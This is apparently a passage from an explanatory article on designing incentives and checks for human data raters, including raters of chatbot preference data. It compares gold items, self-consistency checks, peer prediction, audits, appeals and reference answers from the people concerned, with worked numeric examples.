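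Honest raters and guessers both pass checks that use undisputed items. If raters know that every check uses an undisputed item, they have no reason to guess the expected answer on disputed items, because those can't be checks. They still have to read each item, at least quickly, to find out whether it is disputed.

Letting a reward model choose the items is circular, however, because the model learnt from earlier raters' labels. The posts that quote a slur, which an auditor wrongly marks as hateful, are an example. Raters using their own judgement call 10% of these posts hateful, and a model that had learnt this rate would favour the right answer with a certainty of 0.8. As more raters adopted the auditor's rule, the certainty would fall, reaching zero when about 44% had adopted it. The model would then favour the wrong answer, with a certainty of 0.64 at 80% adoption and 1 when every rater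 followed the rule. The procedure would therefore leave these posts out while raters disagreed about them and bring them back as gold items once all raters made the same mistake. Experts can prevent this if they answer each candidate item from the guidelines before seeing the model's choice.

Selecting for agreement also removes hard cases. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots know when to apply a user's stored preferences, kept only items that three people had labelled identically. It excluded cases such as a distinctive format that some people find readable and others think inappropriate in a formal message. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because raters could not agree on the better output. Unanimity doesn't prove that an item is clear either, because when careful people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, three of them will still all agree a quarter of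 the time.

Adding gold items reduces the role of luck only slowly. If each rater's effort were fixed, a longer test would quickly make the result almost certain. But raters who are sure to pass can work less, so the buyer has to set the pass mark close to the effort it wants, and luck still decides some results. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, even with the best pass-or-fail bonus, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items. By this formula, going from 25 gold items to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

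### Asking the same question twice

Instead of comparing raters with an auditor, a buyer can compare them with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose repeating some items later in the work and counting how often a rater gives the same answer again. Their formula is

P(same answer) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

As before, η is the share of items that the rater judges carefully. The new term, δ, is the share of those items on which the rater is undecided, so their second answer is no better than a coin flip. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of their answers, a rater who is careful on 80% of items repeats 86%, and one who always flips a coin repeats half.

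Under this method, a rater who sincerely prefers response B when most people prefer A scores as well as anyone else. The method also needs far fewer checks than audits, which can take hundreds of items per rater when opinions differ. Suppose careful people split 80 to 20 on every item, and the buyer wants to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful on 80% of items, with a 10% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

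| What the buyer compares the rater with | Items needed |
|---|---|
| An auditor whose preferences split 80 to 20 as well | About 1,130 |
| An auditor who always gives the majority's answer | About 320 |
| The rater's own earlier answers (δ = 0.1) | About 65 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare ways of turning the score into pay. As the number of checks *n* grows, the gap from the ideal result shrinks at a rate of 1/*n* if pay rises steadily with the score, which is faster than the 1/√(*n* log *n*) rate for a bonus with a cutoff. When an auditor does the scoring, pay that rises steadily also puts less pressure on raters to guess, because a single mismatch can't cost them the whole bonus, as it can near a cutoff.

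Careful raters may be less consistent than the method requires. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for raters who had scored the same chatbot response more than once. One rater scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 the first time and 54 the second. That rater may have had no settled opinion. The paper also notes that the more widely used preference datasets rarely contain repeated items, so buyers can't check them this way afterwards.

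Raters may also remember their earlier answers or write them down. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a check that needs no repeated questions. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. This check is harder to prepare for, but each test reveals less. Someone who flips a coin for every answer passes it 75% of the time but repeats an earlier answer only half the time.

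Neither check can detect a consistent mistake. A rater who always picks the longer response, without reading either one, gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated and scores 100%, while the careful rater scores 95%. The formula fails here because it assumes that careless raters choose at random.

Length strongly influences real raters. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that people picked the better of two texts more often than chance, but the better texts were usually longer. The researchers then rewrote the worse texts to reverse which text in each pair was longer, and had returning raters judge 300 of these pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the raters' advantage over chance was associated with length.

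A self-consistency check gives raters no reason to learn an auditor's wrong rule, but it won't detect raters who have already learnt it, because they pass by applying it consistently.

### Combining peers with audits

Many buyers already compare raters with one another. *CMHG* (2025), a collection of news headlines in minority languages of China, paid raters 0.25 yuan for an answer on the majority's side and another 0.25 yuan if it was also close to the average. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that combining peer prediction, such as the peer truth serum, with occasional audits can require more audits than auditing alone.

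Suppose students grade essays and earn $1 for matching the teaching assistant's grade. As in the earlier example, careful reading takes effort worth 5 cents to the student and raises the chance of a match by 20 points, here from 60% to 80%. That adds 20 cents to the expected pay for a checked essay. If unchecked essays pay a fixed amount, checking 25% of essays is enough to make careful reading worthwhile, because 25% of 20 cents is 5 cents.

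Now suppose that unchecked essays instead pay 20 cents for matching another student, and that the other students all grade by length. Someone who does the same always matches them, while a careful reader matches them 60% of the time, say, and loses 8 cents on average on each unchecked essay. If *p* is the share of essays checked, careful reading pays only when

20*p* ≥ 5 + 8(1 − *p*)

The assistant therefore has to check at least 46% of the essays. With fixed pay, the checks only have to make up for one student's effort, whatever the others do, but with peer payments they also have to make up for what the student loses by leaving the group.

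The theorem applies when every rater would earn more by using the shared shortcut than by reporting honestly, if reading took no effort and nobody checked. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly natural conditions, this is true of every widely applicable peer-prediction scheme they knew of.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach a more favourable view of peer prediction in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They measure a scoring scheme by the share of items a buyer would have to check against the truth to motivate raters equally well. A scheme with an equivalence of 1 is as good as checking every item, and one with an equivalence of 0 is no better than paying at random. They calculate the equivalence by measuring how closely raters' scores follow the true quality of their work, then finding the rate of checking that gives an equally close match.

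In one simulation, 50 raters each labelled 50 items, with error rates taken from real crowdsourced data. When the raters made 60% of full effort, simple matching and the peer truth serum both did better than checking 60% of the items. When raters made little effort, the two methods were only as good as checking a small share of the items, because a score that depends on other people's careless answers is mostly noise.

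The two results differ partly because the buyer pays raters differently in each. Gao and colleagues fix the reward for a match, while Xu and colleagues rank the raters and let the buyer choose the prizes. A buyer who is free to double the reward can halve the number of checks and keep the same incentive.

The raters' shortcuts matter more. In Gao and colleagues' model, careless raters all see the same superficial feature and can agree perfectly by using it. In the simulation, careless raters answer independently and at random, so they rarely agree, and all the raters report what they see. Xu and colleagues accept that many real settings have signals that are easy to spot and that raters share. When people rate chatbot responses, for instance, they can judge whether a response sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true. Gao and colleagues' warning still applies to work like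 this.

The most convenient shortcut for raters to share today is a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring method meant to remove the advantage of using one. The buyer has a language model label the items and groups them by that label. Within each group, a rater earns a point for agreeing with a peer on the same item and loses a point when the rater's answer on one item matches the peer's answer on a different item.

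For posts that the model calls harmless, a rater who copies the model always says "harmless". If the peer says "harmless" for 90% of these posts, the copier agrees with the peer 90% of the time, whether they are rating the same post or different ones, so the copier's score is zero. A rater who reads the posts agrees with the peer more often on the same post than on different ones, and so earns a positive score.

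The method worked best in tests when the buyer and the cheating raters used the same model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can catch raters who copy a model or answer at random on some items. It may miss people who first form their own view and then mix it with the model's answer. To use the method against raters who predict an auditor, a buyer would have to write down what those raters predict, which requires already knowing the auditor's habit.

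Audits can also go further if the buyer uses them selectively. Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, use gold items on a few raters to judge the rest through shared work, much as Della Penna and Reid do, but also allow for the first raters' mistakes. Suppose a buyer knows from gold items that one rater is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. A second rater matches the first on 68% of the items they share. If the second rater is right with probability *a*, then

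0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.68

so *a* is also 80%, and the second rater loses nothing for the first one's errors. Pay depends on the rater's accuracy on true "yes" items plus their accuracy on true "no" items, minus one, so always giving the same answer earns nothing.

The calculation assumes the two raters make mistakes independently and treat all the items in a batch the same way. If both have learnt the same wrong rule, they match more often, which makes the second rater look more accurate than they are.

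*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) reduces the number of audits by making the chance of an audit depend on the rater's answer. Suppose careful people call 20% of posts hateful, and any two of them agree on "hateful" for 12% of posts and disagree on 16%. A rater earns $1 only if the post is audited and the answers match, and reading a post carefully costs the rater 2 cents in effort. A careful rater then matches the auditor 84% of the time, and one who always says "harmless" matches 80% of the time. If every answer is equally likely to be audited, the buyer has to audit half the posts for the 4-point advantage to cover the effort of careful reading.

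If the buyer instead audits 20% of "hateful" answers and 5% of "harmless" ones, a rater who always gives the same answer earns 4 cents on average, whichever answer it is. A careful rater earns 6 cents, or 4 cents after subtracting the cost of effort. Slightly higher audit rates make careful rating the best choice, and the auditor now checks only about 8% of posts. Fewer audits also give raters fewer corrections that could teach them the auditor's habits.

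However, Zarkoob and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, assume that the auditor always reports an honest, independent observation. All these schemes reduce the cost of catching careless raters, but they rely on the honesty of whoever supplies the reference answers. A rater who predicts a biased auditor's answers still passes, and scores higher than an honest rater.

### Asking for the expected answer separately

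A buyer can also ask raters for two answers, their own and the one they expect somebody else to give. *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) tested this with 1,590 Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Participants read statements on subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage, and rated from 0 to 1 how well each met a given definition of an argument. They then estimated the average answer others would give.

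Democrats' and Republicans' estimates were much closer together than their own answers. In the larger of two experiments, the gap between the parties' medians fell from 0.15 for their own answers to 0.02 for their estimates on arguments that reflected Democratic views, and from 0.14 to 0.01 on arguments that reflected Republican views. A bonus for accurate estimates made no noteworthy difference.

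The estimates agreed with each other more than with people's actual answers. For the Democratic arguments, people's own answers averaged about 0.67, but the average estimate was about 0.58. This may be because participants exaggerated how negatively Republicans would judge these arguments, as they did in the second experiment, which asked about each party separately. The researchers had chosen only statements that fitted the definition, so people's own answers were also closer to the correct answer than the estimates were.

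Even so, the estimates can be useful when a buyer has few raters. With fewer than 19 answers per statement, they came closer to the whole population's average than people's own answers did. The researchers found this using four statements, which they picked because the parties disagreed on them.

Jakobsen and colleagues asked about other participants, but a buyer could instead ask raters to predict the auditor's answer, use only that prediction for the agreement score, and take the labels from the raters' own answers. Guessing what the auditor would say would then not change the labels. Differences between the raters' own answers and their predictions would also help reveal the auditor's mistakes. If raters called 10% of slur-quoting posts hateful but expected the auditor to call 80% of them hateful, the buyer would have good reason to review these posts, including those the auditor had never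 seen.

The weak point is that nothing rewards care in a rater's own answer. Some raters would give the expected answer as their own to save time, and others would do so because they feared that their own answer might count against them. The buyer could check attention with repeated items or undisputed gold items, but honesty would still depend on raters trusting the buyer.

### Checking the auditor

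None of the schemes described so far would correct a wrong reference answer by itself. To correct one, a buyer needs a second auditor who works from the guidelines without seeing the first auditor's verdict or the rater's label, because someone who sees the earlier answers may defer to them.

In the slur example, 4% of posts quote a slur, so a blind second audit of 100 randomly chosen audited posts would cover about four of the first auditor's mistakes. The buyer could instead sample only the posts on which the rater and the first auditor disagreed.

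| Raters who have adopted the auditor's rule | Share of disagreements in which the auditor is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 80% | 20% |
| All | 0% |

Rechecking items where raters disagree with the expected answer works very well at first for finding mistakes in that answer. It works less well as raters learn to repeat a mistake, and fails completely once they all do. Buyers therefore need to recheck disagreements early, and some agreements as well.

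*OSReward* (2026), a test of AI models that judge how well other AI systems operate a computer, built its reference answers with a similar process. Three graduate students labelled each recording independently and wrote down their reasons. If they disagreed, the recording went to more experienced researchers, who could compare the reasons as well as the answers. The team also rechecked the hardest recordings. The process took about 800 hours. A buyer may be able to put that much work into a stock of gold items, but hardly into every label.

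Appeals let raters help find mistakes. Appen already lets raters contest gold items and corrects their scores if the buyer agrees. But correcting the score doesn't give raters a financial reason to answer honestly. Suppose a rater knows that a post is harmless and that the auditor will call it hateful, and a mismatch costs $20. A rater who gives the expected answer loses nothing, while an honest rater loses $20 unless an appeal succeeds. Even if every appeal succeeded, the honest rater would only do as well as the one who gave the expected answer.

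If a successful appeal also pays a bonus *B*, the honest answer pays better when

P(appeal succeeds) > 20/(20 + *B*)

An appeal's chance of success has to exceed 80% with a $5 bonus and 50% with a $20 bonus. The time an appeal takes raises these thresholds, while reluctance to lie lowers them. A small charge for failed appeals would discourage hopeless ones, but it would also deter poorly paid raters from making good ones.

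The buyer should also correct the score of everyone who gave the right answer, and publish the appeal decision so that other raters and auditors can follow it. Raters will then try to predict what the person deciding appeals will say, which does much less harm than predicting one auditor's private habits if the decisions follow the written guidelines. However, appeals help only if raters aren't afraid to use them.

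### Reference answers from the people concerned

When labels are meant to represent somebody's judgement, the buyer can ask that person for the reference answer. For example, paid raters often judge whether a web page suits a search, but only the person who typed the search knows what they were looking for.

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing used this idea. Real searchers gave careful feedback on their own results. The researchers then tried different language models and instructions, and picked the combination that agreed best with the searchers. That model could then label new results in large numbers.

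Language models matched the searchers' own answers best, followed by trained and closely monitored raters, then crowd workers with little training. Paid raters can all make the same mistake. For example, some people type a search to reach a particular website, and raters who don't realise this rate that website too low. Comparing their ratings with the searcher's own answer reveals the mistake.

A rater scored this way can still earn more by predicting the reference answer, but that means predicting what the searcher wanted, which is the rater's job. A rater who predicts an auditor's answer loses points wherever the auditor and the searcher differ.

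The published experiments used an older public collection in which trained assessors had written the search topics and judged the results themselves. The experiments also show how much a model's labels can depend on small changes in the wording of its instructions. With the shortest instructions, GPT-4 agreed with the assessors at a kappa of 0.38. Adding a sentence that told it to act as a search quality rater lowered kappa to 0.32. Thomas and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability makes good reference answers even more necessary.

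For chatbots, the people concerned are often the users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preference labels from ordinary users, with quality control built into how they give the labels. But users can be careless too, and those who respond may not be typical. When the task is to apply a company's policy, whoever wrote the policy is the person to ask.

The people concerned may also disagree. If 70% of a community finds a post hateful, a single reference answer of "hateful" counts the other 30% as wrong. The buyer could record the percentage and ask raters to estimate it, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error. A rater would then do best by reporting their honest estimate. However, this measures how well raters know the community, not what they think of the post themselves.

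A buyer who wants raters' own views can judge their reasons instead of their answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large project that did this while building a dataset of people's preferences among chatbot responses. Each rater first completed ten training tasks with attention tests and explained every choice in writing. During the main work, the project asked for written reasons for 28% of the choices. It removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks, for reasons including poor explanations, pasted text and suspected use of AI.

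A rater with an unusual preference could pass by explaining it well. A rater who guessed the popular answer and invented a reason could also pass, but would gain nothing over an honest rater. The auditor still has to decide what counts as a good reason, and may favor reasons that resemble their own.

The table compares the schemes, assuming in each case that the buyer carries them out well.

| Scheme | Low effort | Shared bias | Auditor error | Does a rater who only predicts the auditor pass? |
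|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed gold items | Detects it on easy items | Misses it on disputed items | Avoids it only if the gold answers are right | Yes, but gains nothing |
| Repeated items | Detects random answers, but not a fixed shortcut | No | No, but doesn't reward copying it | Yes, but gains nothing |
| Peer prediction alone | Discourages it unless raters share a shortcut | No | No | Yes, if other raters do the same |
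| Peer prediction with audits | Discourages it if audits are frequent enough | Only if the auditor doesn't share it | No | Yes, and can beat an honest rater |
| Separate own and expected answers | Needs another check | Can reveal a bias that raters recognise in others | Can reveal it | Yes, without changing the labels if raters' own answers are honest |
| Blind second audits and paid appeals | No | Only if the second auditor doesn't share it | Corrects it | Often, but gains less |
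| Reference answers from the people concerned | Detects it | Detects it where raters differ from those people | Removes the auditor from the scoring | Not where the auditor differs from those people |
| Written reasons | Detects much of it | Leaves minority views in the data | Still depends on who judges the reasons | Yes, with a plausible reason, but gains nothing |
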